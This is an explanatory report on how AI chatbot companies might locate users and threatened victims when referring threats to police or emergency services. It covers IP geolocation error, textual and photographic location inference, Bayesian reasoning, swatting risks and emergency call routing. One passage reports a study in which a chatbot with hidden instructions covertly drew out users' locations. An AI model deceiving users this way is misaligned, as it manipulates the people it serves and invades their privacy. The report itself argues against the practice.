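An IP-based location estimate can be accurate enough to identify someone's country but far too imprecise to identify their house. The lowest median error in Nabi and colleagues' study was 3 kilometres, for IP2Location on fixed connections, which means half of those estimates were off by more than that. A circle with a 3-kilometre radius covers about 28 square kilometres, which in a dense city can contain a few hundred thousand people.

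Databases can also make a guess look more precise than it is. MaxMind attaches an accuracy radius to its estimates, but Nabi and colleagues found that the true location lay outside it in 51% of the observations. In the worst tenth of cases, the true error was at least ten times the stated radius.

People who treat an IP address's coordinates as a street address can be led to the wrong place, such as a farm in Butler County, Kansas. When MaxMind could not place an IP address more precisely than within the United States, it used a default point near the middle of the country, and its rounded coordinates for that point fell on the farm. According to IAPP's *When Internet mapping goes horribly wrong*, 600 million addresses shared that default.

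For years, police and angry strangers came to the farm looking for criminals. Courthouse News lists stolen cars, tax fraud, stolen credit cards and "suicide calls" among the reasons, so some visitors may have been looking for someone in danger who was somewhere else. The journalist Kashmir Hill identified the cause in 2016, and MaxMind moved the default location to the middle of a lake. In Ars Technica's *Kansas couple sues IP mapping firm*, the family's lawyer said the sheriff's office had visited again about a month earlier, well after Hill's article. MaxMind settled the family's lawsuit in 2017.

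More than 17 million IP addresses pointed to Tony Pav's home in Ashburn, Virginia, according to connected.app, and police looking for a stolen government laptop nearly broke down his door.

A company deciding between American and Canadian police could have safely used the Kansas default, because the farm was in the United States, like the American IP addresses mapped to it. The mistake was to send people to a house when the database identified only the country.

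Police normally trace an IP address to a home by asking the internet provider which customer had it at the time, not by looking it up on a map. A company making a referral should therefore include the IP address, the exact time and time zone, and the port number if it has one. It should label any estimated location as an estimate and give the likely error. Even a correct customer record identifies only who pays for the connection, and someone else in the household may have written the threat.

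How precisely the company must locate the user also depends on who receives the report. If it goes to a national police agency, the company may need to know only the user's country, because the agency can trace the user and pass the case to a local force, as South Korea's did. To contact local police directly, the company needs to know the user's town, which an IP address on a mobile network often doesn't show.

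### Should companies collect everyone's location?

Companies could avoid much of this guesswork by constantly recording each device's precise location. This would help in some emergencies, but the loss of privacy would be enormous. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and OpenAI made hundreds of referrals in a quarter, so almost everyone whose location was recorded would never have an emergency that required it.

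Location records can reveal where people live and work, whom they visit and whether they attend a clinic or a place of worship. Hackers could steal these records, and governments could demand them. Constant tracking might also discourage people from asking a chatbot about illness, abuse or their own violent thoughts. The people most determined to hide could refuse permission or fake their location, so the records would be most complete for those who posed the least danger.

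A company can wait until it needs a user's precise location before asking for it. If a user says he has taken an overdose, the chatbot could ask him to share his location so that help can reach him, much as a phone can send its location during an emergency call. This works best when the user wants help. A man planning to kill his former partner may refuse, and the request could warn him that someone is watching. He may also have closed the app before a human reviewer sees what he wrote.

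These gaps don't justify tracking everyone. A company can usually choose a country from the IP address, time zone and account details, which it often already has. It can keep IP addresses for a limited time and look up a user's location only after a reviewer decides that the danger is serious. If police then need the exact house, they can ask the internet provider about that one customer.

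## What can the conversation reveal about where the user and victim are?

An IP address, a phone number and a billing address can help a company locate a user, but not the person he is threatening. She may never have used the service. If she has, the company would have to match her account to a name in someone else's conversation, and since many people share a name, it could easily give the police a stranger's records. What the user has written or uploaded will usually be the only evidence of where the victim is.

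The user's location sometimes indicates the victim's. If a man writes that he will be at his ex-wife's door in twenty minutes, she is probably a short drive away, so his phone or IP address also gives a rough idea of where she is. If he has booked a flight to see her, she could be almost anywhere, and the company has to look for clues to her location in the conversation.

### Clues in the text

Place names are the most obvious clue, but different places often have the same name. A user who threatens "the high school in London" may well mean London, Ontario. In the database of 51,249 place names used in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026), 17% belonged to more than one place, and 56% of the American names were repeated within the United States. Repeats within a country don't matter when a company is only choosing which country to alert, but a company that picks the wrong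 Springfield will alert the wrong police department.

Language models can often use the surrounding text to work out which place the writer means. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) describes an earlier model that put 90% of the place names in one test within 161 kilometres of the correct location. That is usually close enough to identify the country, though parts of France and Italy are within 161 kilometres of Geneva.

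Users who don't name a town may still mention an institution or document that points to a country. Only Canada has an RCMP, and a "possession and acquisition licence" is a Canadian gun licence. Other terms are less specific. A pupil in "Year 11" could be in England, Australia or New Zealand, and dozens of countries use dollars or euros. Date formats are even weaker evidence of place, and they can also mislead about time. An attack planned for 04/07 is in April if the writer is American and in July if the writer is British.

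Dialect can reveal where a writer is, even when the writer doesn't intend it to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. But people who write in a second language, or paste in text that software has polished, leave fewer such clues.

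Several weak clues can together be strong evidence of where someone is, or appear to be. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a comment that mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area", a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a spiced milky tea. The paper infers that the writer is in Doha, the capital of Qatar. This is a sensible guess, but Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, also has an Industrial Area, and people drink karak there too.

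### How well do models locate a writer?

Research on inferring people's locations from their writing began out of concern for privacy. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for each author's location, age and other traits. GPT-4's first guess at the location was right 86% of the time. They then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, addresses and organisations, and GPT-4 still got about 55% right.

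The researchers had no independent record of where these people lived, so they read the profiles and used only the answers they were fairly sure of. This gave them location labels for 232 of the 520 profiles. The 86% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on profiles that a human could place. More than half of the profiles may not have contained enough information to infer a location.

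In a more recent study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and asked them where they lived. They removed messages in which users described themselves outright, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to name each user's country. It was right for 95% of the Indian users, 81% of the Brazilians, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis, or about 81% overall.

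The model tended to mistake fluent English or technical skill for a sign that the writer was American or British. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom 113 times out of 124. If a company relied on guesses like these, its errors would send Nigerian and Pakistani conversations to American and British police.

Some of the other results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Nobody in the study lived in Portugal or Angola, so the model could safely treat Portuguese as a sign of Brazil. Zaman and Garimella also describe their filtering inconsistently. In one passage they say they removed named entities, which would include towns, but in another they say they used the software that finds those names only for a separate audit. Leaving the town names in would have made the task easier.

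The country may be much harder to identify from a threatening conversation. The first 5% of a donated history was often enough to identify it, but those histories averaged roughly a thousand messages, so 5% would be about fifty. Someone who opens a new account to write a threat might send three. Before filtering, only about 4% of the donated messages were mainly about location or travel, so a short conversation may well contain none. The donors also had no reason to hide where they were, and they weren't writing in a rage.

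The larger problem is that these studies try to locate the writer. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of what an AI assistant's outgoing messages reveal, instructs the model to distinguish the writer from relatives and other people, who would include a victim. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) comes closer to covering victims, reporting that a model with access to some of a person's phone data could often infer things about people in their social circle. But a threatening conversation seldom comes with the user's calendar and contacts, and none of these studies measures how often a model can work out where a third person is.

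### Photographs

A photograph may be better evidence of where the victim is, because a user who uploads a picture of the victim's front door has shown where he expects to find her. The file may contain GPS coordinates if the phone recorded them and no app has removed them. Otherwise a model has to infer the location from the buildings, plants, road markings and signs in the picture.

Recent models usually get the country right. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each identified the correct country in 24 of 27 questions (89%). With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 96%. Fable 5 got 58% of the city questions right. The models in *GeoAgent* (2026) identified the correct country 52% to 81% of the time and the correct city 14% to 50% of the time.

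Models score lower on harder pictures. In *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026), the best model identified the country in 78% of 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, chosen because they had few landmarks or readable signs. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. In *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models scored up to 42.7% higher on scenes from YouTube videos, mostly of Europe and America, than on scenes from the Chinese site Bilibili. Letting the models search the web did not reliably help them choose the country.

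Rare, very large errors matter more than the typical error when choosing a country. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 kilometres but a mean error of 521, because most of its guesses were close and a few were extremely far off. Extra pictures can help. When *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) combined three photographs from the same social media post, the median error was about 2 kilometres for GPT-5 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.5.

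Signs are useful for locating a scene unless they conflict with the rest of it. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop sign in Holland, Michigan, which may suggest the Netherlands. They edited the signs in 5,111 scenes to suggest somewhere else and had 20 models guess the locations. The median error rose from 282 to 1,347 kilometres, and the share of guesses off by more than 2,500 kilometres rose from 12% to 32%.

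The user's description of a photograph can mislead a model in a similar way. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed five models street photographs from 30 cities, each with a true but vague hint such as "I took this photo near" a local landmark. When the models could seldom recognise the scene without help, their typical answer was exactly as far from the true location as the place named in the hint, because they had more or less repeated what the user told them.

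Zhang and Wang also asked the models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. When a model wrongly agreed, it gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of cases, so a reviewer shouldn't use a model's confidence to check a user's story. The experiment doesn't show that models would accept the wrong country, because the false locations were at most 6 kilometres away.

### Combining the clues

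A company can use Bayes' rule to combine a new clue with what it already believes. The clue's weight depends on how much more likely it would be in one country than in another. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method.

Suppose a user connects through a VPN. From the IP address and what it knows about that VPN, the company thinks there is a 70% chance he is in the Netherlands, a 10% chance he is in Canada and a 20% chance he is elsewhere. His messages contain Canadian terms for schools and the police. The company estimates that 20% of comparable users in Canada would use such terms, against 0.2% of users anywhere else. The probability that he is in Canada is then:

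(0.10 × 0.20) / [(0.10 × 0.20) + (0.90 × 0.002)] = 0.0200 / 0.0218 ≈ 0.92

The probability of Canada has risen from 10% to about 92%, while that of the Netherlands has fallen from 70% to about 6%. The shift is this large because the clue is 100 times as likely in Canada as outside it. Whether 92% is enough to alert the Canadian police also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose the company notices a second Canadian term and multiplies the odds by 100 again, raising the probability to 99.9%. That would be justified if the two terms were independent, but someone who mentions the RCMP while describing a Canadian school will often mention Grade 11 too, wherever he is. He may have copied both from one news story about Tumbler Ridge. Given the first term, the second might be only 1.2 times as likely to appear if he is in Canada as if he is elsewhere, which would bring the probability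 to 93%.

The 0.2% estimate is even weaker. It is right only if hardly anyone outside Canada would use these terms, but people write stories set in Canada, and some may want to look Canadian. If 5% of comparable users elsewhere would use them, users in Canada are only four times as likely to do so.

| Assumption about the clues | How much likelier in Canada | Probability of Canada |
|---|---|---|
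| One clue, rare outside Canada | 100 times | 92% |
| Two clues, treated as independent | 10,000 times | 99.9% |
| Two clues, probably from the same source | 120 times | 93% |
| One clue, which 5% of users elsewhere would also use | 4 times | 31% |

In the last case, the Netherlands is again the most likely country, at 54%. The probability of Canada drops below 50% once about 2.2% of users elsewhere would write this way. A company would struggle to tell 0.2% from 2.2% without many past cases in which it had learned the user's true location.

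A company should estimate the user's location and the victims' location separately. A man in Amsterdam who threatens a school in British Columbia would also use Canadian terms, which would be good evidence of where the victims are but poor evidence of where he is. The VPN address may be irrelevant to the estimate of the victims' location.

### Fiction, copied text and travel

Place details in a conversation may describe the setting of a story rather than the location of the user or a victim. A novelist in Oslo writing a thriller set in Toronto will use Toronto's street names and police force, and someone role-playing a detective may do the same. If there is no real threat, there may be nobody to alert. Earlier messages can help show whether the user is writing fiction, for instance if they have been asking for feedback on chapter three, but a real attacker could also present his plan as a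 novel.

Copied text can lead a service to confuse the victim with the attacker. A woman might paste in a message in which her former husband threatens to kill her, and ask the chatbot what to do. If the service assumes she wrote the threat, it may report her as the attacker. Her IP address shows roughly where she, the victim, is, and the husband's message may contain the only clues to his location.

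A traveler's language may not indicate where they are. A Canadian student in Amsterdam will probably keep using Canadian words for school and the police, so in the Bayesian example the clue would be more common in the Netherlands than the company assumed. Words like "here", "tonight" and "when I get back" are often better evidence of where someone is now. A photograph shows where it was taken, but it may be years old, or the user may have found it online.

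### Framing an innocent person

Some people give false locations to hurt someone. *Swatting* means reporting an invented violent emergency so that armed police rush to the victim's address. In 2017, a police officer in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch while responding to a hoax call, and according to Fortune (2023), the city later agreed to pay $5 million to settle a lawsuit. The caller may be in another country. The American television network A&E describes another fatal swatting, in which the caller was a minor living overseas.

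In a survey of emergency call centres for the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), 641 of 766 respondents had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the previous year, most often at private homes. Answering was voluntary, so centres that had experienced swatting may have been more likely to take part. The report also describes swatters using real personal details, such as relatives' names, to make their stories convincing.

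A swatter could try the same thing through a chatbot by posing as his target and confessing to a murder at the target's address. The police might find this more convincing than an anonymous call, because the report would come from a well-known company whose staff had reviewed it. A swatter would also supply the details that make a threat look credible, such as a full name and street address.

In November 2025, someone used a suicide hotline's chat service to falsely report that a man in Waupun, Wisconsin, had shot his wife and was about to shoot his daughter. According to KFIZ's *Local swatting incident quickly proven false, but that’s not always the case*, one officer knew the man had moved out of the reported address years earlier, and a deputy knew he wasn't married. The police reached the man and closed the call within 25 minutes.

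Those officers exposed the hoax because they knew the man. Police in another country would not have known him, so a report sent to the wrong place can also fail to reach the people best able to recognise it as false.

The company can check the name and address in the conversation against the payment card and IP address, and look at how old the account is. A mismatch or a new account is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a hoax, since a real attacker may use a VPN and a new account. The company should also tell the police which details it has confirmed and which it has only from the user. If it says "The user gave this address, and we have not verified it", the police might telephone or watch the house first rather than break down the door.

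### Should the chatbot ask?

Asking the user is the simplest way to resolve many of these doubts. When someone has received a threat or is hiding from an attacker, "Which town are you in?" is a natural question, and the answer may be the best evidence the company will get. The chatbot can explain that it needs the location to suggest the right emergency number or people who could help.

Asking a threatening user where he is could put him on his guard, as could requesting his phone's location. He might then stop writing, act sooner or lie. A false answer may do more damage than no answer, because it looks like direct evidence and a reviewer may give it more weight than a dozen small clues in the text. Asking where the victim lives can also sound like an offer to help with the plan.

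The chatbot could try to learn where the user is without asking directly. In 2023, Staab and colleagues simulated this with a chatbot that seemed to be making friendly conversation but had hidden instructions to learn where the user lived. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal their location. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot worked out the location 60% of the time. Real people might be more or less careful than the simulated users, but the method could plausibly work.

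Companies shouldn't have chatbots trick users into revealing where they or their intended victims are. To catch a few dangerous people, a chatbot would have to deceive many harmless ones, including people who talk about violent thoughts because they are afraid of acting on them. When a user wants help, the chatbot can ask openly for a location. When a user makes threats, trained reviewers can look for clues to location in what the user has already written.

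Any estimate of the victim's location should go only to those reviewers. A model that can find a woman's house from a photograph for the police could also find it for the man who uploaded the photograph, who may not know where she lives.

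## Can an AI service simply call the emergency number?

An emergency number connects callers to help near themselves, so a company can't rely on it to send help to a threatened person far away, even if it knows roughly where that person is. Suppose the victim is in Annemasse, France, and the company's reviewer is in San Francisco. Dialling 911 would connect the reviewer to a centre in San Francisco, which has no patrol cars in France. Dialling 112, the European emergency number, would reach the same centre or nobody.

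### What happens when someone dials

An ordinary telephone number reaches the same line or organisation wherever the call starts, but emergency numbers such as 112, 911 and 999 are short codes with no fixed destination. When someone dials one, the network recognises an emergency call, estimates where the caller is and connects the call to the emergency call centre responsible for that area. A call-taker there finds out what is wrong and sends help, or passes the caller to a service that can.

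In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, generally requires phone companies to send a location and a callback number with each 911 call. Local governments typically run the call centres, according to the FCC's *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026), so a call that reaches the wrong one has to be transferred. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, distinguishes two uses of the caller's location. The network uses it to choose the centre, and the call-taker uses it to decide where to send help. The network only needs to know the district, so sending help requires a more precise location, one that leads an ambulance crew to the right door.

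Emergency numbers contain no country code, so the network where the call starts treats them as local. Mobile phones often recognise a foreign emergency number and connect the call to the local service, which helps tourists who dial the number they know from home. The same number may not work from an office line abroad. Adding a country code seldom helps, although a few countries allow it.

### Locating the caller

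A landline has a fixed address, so the phone company knows in advance which centre should get its emergency calls. For mobile phones, American carriers traditionally chose the centre by the location of the first cell tower to receive the call. If a tower in northern Virginia picks up a call from Washington, DC, the network sends it to a centre in Virginia, whose staff can't dispatch help to Washington.

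An industry group estimated that tower-based routing sends 12% of wireless 911 calls to the wrong centre. In the FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024), the regulator applied that rate to the roughly 158 million wireless calls that centres reported for 2022:

158 million × 0.12 ≈ 19 million misrouted calls a year

NENA, the American association for 911 professionals, gives a higher estimate of 23 million misrouted calls, which the chair of the FCC quoted when announcing new rules. The problem is worse near boundaries. Data from a trial in Palm Beach County, Florida, suggested that 20% to 50% of calls along the edges of some centres' areas went to the wrong centre.

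Anecdotal evidence suggests that a transfer usually takes about a minute, and one network operator told the FCC that it takes 15 to 90 seconds. The FCC estimates that better routing would save 13,837 lives a year if it cut response times by a minute, but the evidence behind this estimate doesn't justify such a precise figure. Some individual cases show the harm more clearly. In December 2015, Shanell Anderson drowned after accidentally driving into a pond near a county line in Georgia. She had called 911, but a tower in the next county picked up the call, and dispatchers lost minutes working out which county she was in.

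The FCC now requires carriers to route calls by the phone's own location when they can determine it quickly and accurately enough. The location must be accurate to within 165 metres with at least 90% confidence. An IP address would not normally meet this standard, because the location it gives is often wrong by kilometres. If the phone's location doesn't meet the requirements, the carrier uses the best information it has, which may still be the cell tower's location. Nationwide carriers had to comply for voice calls by 13 November 2024 and smaller ones by 13 May 2026 (FCC, 2024). The FCC put off a decision on ordinary text messages.

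Before the location-based routing rules took effect, an FCC lawyer predicted that they would reduce misrouted 911 calls from 23 million a year to more than 3 million, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Votes to Require Carriers to Use Location-Based Routing of 911 Calls*. Komando (2026), in *Why 911 can't always find you when you call*, still describes gaps in the new system.

Many other countries use Advanced Mobile Location (AML), which mainly helps with dispatch. When someone makes an emergency call, the phone automatically works out its position from satellites and nearby wi-fi and sends it to the emergency services by text message or over the internet. The caller doesn't need an app. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA)'s *AML Infographic* explains that Android phones and iPhones everywhere can do this, but only countries that have deployed AML can receive the location. More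 than 30 had deployed it by May 2026, according to EENA's *Advanced Mobile Location*.

All these methods locate the phone that makes the call. If a reviewer in Dublin used a mobile phone to report an attack in Lyon, AML could only supply the reviewer's position in Dublin. Better routing would only deliver the call more reliably to the reviewer's local centre. When a user wants help and can safely call, it is therefore usually better for the chatbot to show a button that dials the emergency number from the user's phone.

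### Looking up the right centre

Newer emergency networks run on internet technology and can look up the responsible centre by location. The lookup uses a protocol called LoST, short for Location-to-Service Translation, which Hardie, Newton and colleagues (2008), in *LoST*, set out in a standard known as RFC 5222. An IETF draft on emergency calling describes roughly this sequence:

1. The phone measures its own position, for example by GPS, or gets it from the network it is using.
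2. The phone or network puts this location in the message that sets up the call.
3. Equipment handling the call sends a LoST server the location and the type of service needed, such as police.
4. The server finds the area that contains the location and returns the internet address of the centre responsible for it.
5. The network connects the call to that address and passes on the location.

Hardie and colleagues define the right emergency centre as the one with jurisdiction over the caller's location, which isn't always the nearest one. To support this, each centre publishes a *service boundary*, the outline of the area it covers, and another IETF standard lets servers exchange these boundaries.

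The drowning of sixteen-year-old Fitz Thomas in the Potomac River in June 2020 shows why the boundary matters. He was at a park on the Virginia bank, opposite Maryland. Tower-based routing sent some of the 911 calls to Virginia and others to Maryland, and working out where he was contributed to the delay in sending help. With accurate coordinates, a LoST server would have returned the address of the Virginia centre for every caller on that bank.

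LoST could be very useful to an AI company because the protocol accepts any location, not just the caller's. A reviewer could enter the coordinates of a threatened school and get the contact address of the centre that covers it. The company would still need a phone system whose calls the centre accepts and permission to use the server.

It would also need a LoST server that covers the school. NENA's *LoST (Location-to-Service Translation) Protocol* explains that the protocol is part of Next Generation 911 in the United States. The country is only partway through the move to that system. Phone companies have to upgrade in two phases, and a local 911 authority must request each one. The Federal Register's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2024) gives nationwide wireless carriers six months after each valid request and some smaller companies a year. In April,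 the FCC (2026) invited comment on Verizon's request for more time with parts of the first phase.

Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, says it has moved nearly 3,500 of the country's roughly 6,000 centres, more than half, to a first-phase internet system. Those centres may not all be able to use LoST. Mountain Media News' *FCC adopts new rules as states transition to Next Generation 911* reports that California, Illinois, New York, Ohio and Virginia have completed the transition or announced upgrades, and that Kentucky expects to finish in 2027.

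Neighbouring systems may not work together even after upgrading. In September 2026, a coalition led by APCO (2026), an association of public-safety communications officials, was still asking the FCC to make interoperability mandatory. The new networks also fail sometimes. The FCC extended its reliability rules in June 2026 after a series of outages, some of which forced residents to use alternative phone numbers, which an AI company would also need.

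LoST was designed to work worldwide. *Location-to-URL Mapping Architecture and Framework* (Schulzrinne, 2009) describes a global system in which different authorities keep their own data and servers refer queries to one another. This system doesn't require worldwide agreement on one operator, but it has gaps wherever an authority hasn't published its boundaries or doesn't let outsiders search them. In the European Union, each member state organises its own emergency services. A company can't fill the gaps just by buying a better map, because it also needs a working way to contact the emergency centre.

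### Reporting an emergency in another country

People have long had the same problem when a friend or relative abroad is in danger. ECC's *PSAP Directory hosted by ECO* (2026), a paper for European telecoms authorities, describes a man in Sweden who was talking to a friend in the United States when the friend said he was going to kill himself. The man called 112, but the Swedish centre had no number for any American centre, and his friend died. The paper does not state whether there would have been time to save the friend.

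Emergency call centres usually have ordinary telephone numbers that work from abroad, but most keep them from the public. EENA's *Calling PSAPs from abroad* (2020) gives fear of malicious calls as the usual reason, since authorities may be unable to trace or prosecute a caller in another country. Some authorities also prefer that people always call their local emergency number and let the local centre contact the right one. Romania adds that a direct call from abroad, unlike an emergency call, wouldn't be free or get priority.

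Estonia publishes its number but keeps the line separate from its main emergency system so that a surge of foreign calls can't block local ones. The line received 350 calls in 2019, and Estonia sent help in response to 105 of them. At the time of EENA's survey, none of the countries that accepted calls from abroad had reported a major increase in malicious calls. This is encouraging, but the survey predates AI voices that could make hoaxes easier.

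| Country | What someone abroad could do in 2020 | In the European directory in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Dial +45 112 | Yes |
| Austria | Dial the country code, area code and emergency number, such as +43 1 133 for Vienna's police | Yes |
| Estonia | Dial the published number, +372 6000 112 | Yes |
| Iceland | Ask for the unpublicised number | Yes |
| Ireland | Ask another country's centre to call | Yes |
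| Spain | Ask another country's centre to call | No |
| Germany | No direct route | No |
| United States | Find the local centre's unpublicised number | No; it has its own directory |

EENA relied on answers from individual members, so a company should check each entry before using it.

The European directory in the table is a confidential list that emergency centres use to contact one another. The European Communications Office in Copenhagen has run it since December 2018. It gives each centre's telephone number, services, opening hours and languages. By April 2026, centres in 28 countries used it, 22 of them EU members. The other five EU members, Germany, Spain, Cyprus, Malta and France, did not take part, though France was preparing to join.

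The directory has helped people in danger. A woman told Lithuania's 112 service that her sister in Sweden had texted her about an attempted rape, and the Lithuanian centre used the directory to pass the report to Sweden. But when a Romanian mother reported that her son was having an epileptic seizure in Cyprus, the Romanian centre had no number to call. It had to go through a consulate, which caused a long delay.

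An AI company can't join the directory, because each centre has to prove its eligibility with a letter from a national authority. If the company had staff in Ireland, for example, they could still dial 112 and ask the Irish centre to contact the one in Sweden, as a worried relative might. A reviewer in San Francisco couldn't count on this, because the European directory has no link to the American one. ECC reports that there have been requests to connect the two.

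Companies should also ask before making this routine. The directory's users forward only 30 to 40 calls a month, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter, or about 67 a month worldwide. Most of those referrals may have concerned places outside Europe or needed no immediate dispatch, but several AI companies together could still add noticeably to the directory's traffic.

A proposed EU law, the Digital Networks Act, would create an official database of centres' numbers, but this too is for centres to contact each other and wouldn't be open to companies. A few centres accept written messages from the public. BEREC's *Access to Emergency Services*, a list from the body of European telecoms regulators, gives email addresses for Greece's 112 service. The centre doesn't receive the sender's location automatically, so the sender has to write it in the message. This is an advantage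 for a company reporting someone else's emergency.

### Internet calls, cars and satellites

An emergency call made over the internet is still routed to a local centre. American rules require internet-telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network to support 911 and to warn customers when it may not work fully. Such a service may route a 911 call by the address the customer registered earlier. A reviewer whose line is registered in San Francisco would then normally reach San Francisco's centre, even from a laptop in Chicago. Changing the address to the victim's might get the call to the right American centre, but it would also give dispatchers a false location for the reviewer.

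Chatbots generally fall outside these rules. In deciding whether to extend 911 duties to a new service, the FCC considers whether it:

- offers live two-way voice calls over the public telephone network;
- leads customers reasonably to expect access to 911;
- competes with traditional phone service;
- could feasibly support emergency calls.

A text chatbot with no phone connection fails the first test. In its draft on modernising 911, the FCC notes that messaging apps, smart speakers and virtual assistants usually offer limited 911 access or none, and asks whether the old tests still make sense. The FCC scheduled the draft for a meeting on 30 September 2026, with comments due on 16 November. The inquiry seems to have gone ahead, since a day after that deadline Dreid (2026) reported on the cable industry's views in *Tech Differences Call For Flexible Next-Gen 911, FCC Told*. Even if the FCC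 extended the rules to chatbots, they would mainly help users call for themselves.

Car companies have dealt with a problem closer to the AI company's. After a crash, some cars in Europe call 112 directly, while others contact a private centre hired by the manufacturer. Staff there see the car's position, try to speak to the people inside and then contact the emergency centre responsible for that place. EENA found that Finland, Ireland and Lithuania gave these private centres unadvertised telephone numbers. This precedent shows that some governments will share restricted numbers with companies that have a clear reason to call.

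Satellite companies also use people as intermediaries. In 2003, the FCC told satellite-phone providers to run emergency call centres because it was not yet practical for the providers to meet the usual 911 location and routing requirements. Staff find out where the caller is and pass the call to the right local centre. Apple's satellite SOS service does something similar with text messages. Users answer questions about the emergency on their phone, which sends the answers with its location. If the local centre can't receive texts, the message goes to a relay centre, where trained staff phone for help.

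An AI company could copy much of this. It could keep a list of tested numbers and have staff on duty day and night who are trained to describe an emergency to a dispatcher. They could stay in contact until the local centre confirmed that it had taken the case. This is a very good model for helping a user who has collapsed after asking for an ambulance, or a woman typing quietly while someone breaks into her home.

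Satellite SOS relay is a weaker model for threats. Someone who presses an SOS button has asked for help, and the device usually sends an accurate location. A man who tells a chatbot that he is about to attack his former partner hasn't agreed to a call, and the company may have only an IP address and a few clues in the text to locate him. Relay staff can ask the person who pressed the button what is happening, but similar questions could alert an attacker. SOS reports also rarely accuse anyone of a crime, so a mistake usually wastes a rescue team's time, while a mistaken report from an AI company could send armed police to an innocent person's home.

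### What the dispatcher needs

Language can slow the call even when the number is right. The directory lists the languages spoken at each centre, which centres find useful. In one case, a Czech transport company called 112 in Czechia about a driver who had fallen seriously ill in a British car park, and the Czech call-taker explained the situation to the London Ambulance Service. An AI company could hire interpreters or use a model to translate, but its staff should keep the user's original words available, because a mistranslated street name could send help to the wrong place and a mistranslated joke could be mistaken for an emergency.

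On a normal emergency call, the dispatcher can call back if the line drops. If an AI company makes the call, the dispatcher will be calling back the company, so the number should reach the person handling the case, who can see the conversation and report any change, rather than a switchboard that is closed outside office hours. If the company knows the user's phone number, it could give that to the dispatcher separately, with a warning if the user may be the attacker.

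The dispatcher also has to decide whether to believe the caller. A stranger who claims to work for OpenAI and reports a gunman at a house in Lyon sounds much like a swatter. Callers can fake the displayed number, so it doesn't prove who they are. Companies could register a callback number with emergency authorities, so that a dispatcher could confirm in seconds that a report came from the company. The user's story could still be false.

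Automatic calls would make these problems worse. Some phones and watches already call for help when they detect a crash or a fall. The FCC draft acknowledges that such alerts can save lives when every second counts, but also that false alarms consume significant time and resources. Suppose an AI company handled 500 million conversations a day and its software wrongly called for help in just one out of every million:

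500,000,000 × 0.000001 = 500 false calls a day

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a very accurate detector shouldn't call the emergency number on its own. American law also restricts the use of artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to emergency lines, and the FCC has treated AI-generated voices as artificial since 2024. The law exempts calls made for emergency purposes, but a company would be unwise to rely on that exemption for large numbers of calls.

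Emergency centres also want people in charge at their end. Intrado reports that nearly half of American 911 professionals already use AI, but that no AI system may dispatch help or close an incident without explicit human authorisation. It would be odd for a chatbot company to require less before placing the call that opens an incident. A reviewer can check the conversation in a minute or two while software finds the number and drafts a short summary.

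### Emergency or investigation?

Most threats that AI companies refer to the police probably shouldn't go to an emergency call centre. A dispatcher can send officers to an address within minutes but doesn't have time to read two months of chat. An investigator can read the conversation, ask an internet provider who was using an IP address and find out whether the user owns a gun, but may not open a report sent over the weekend until Monday.

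The man in Geneva says he will shoot his former partner tonight, so the company should immediately telephone the emergency centre covering her flat and give the address, the threat, any weapon and the time he mentioned. It shouldn't wait to assemble the whole conversation. The man in Bangkok threatens to kill his brother in Leeds on Friday. If it is still Tuesday, British police have time to assess the threat and warn the brother, so the case should go to investigators. A written report through a police contact point would suit them better than a call.

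The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account was also a matter for investigators rather than 911 when OpenAI flagged it, because nobody has suggested that an attack was under way at the time.

The choice between alerting a dispatcher and alerting investigators depends more on how soon someone has to act than on how violent the plan is. A detailed plan to bomb a stadium next month should go to investigators, while a vague message from someone who says he is standing outside a house with a knife should go to a dispatcher. Some cases become urgent later. If the man in Bangkok writes on Wednesday that he has landed early and is in a taxi to his brother's house, the company should call the centre in Leeds and tell the investigators it has done so.

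## Which country must be told under European law?

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online services, requires some companies to report suspected threats to people's lives or safety and defines which member states should get the report. EUR-Lex (2026), the Union's legal database, lists the Act as in force, and a correction published in March 2026 does not affect the English text.

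### What a company has to report

The duty falls on *hosting services*, such as social networks and cloud storage, which store information for their users. According to guidance from the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, the largest platforms and search engines have had to report since 25 August 2023, and hosting services of every size since 17 February 2024.

Eurojust's *Digital Services Act and Access to Information Held by Service Providers* (2024), a guide from the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, explains that the Act also covers foreign services with a substantial connection to the Union. A significant number of users in a member state can establish this connection, and so can advertising in its language. A company that breaches the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

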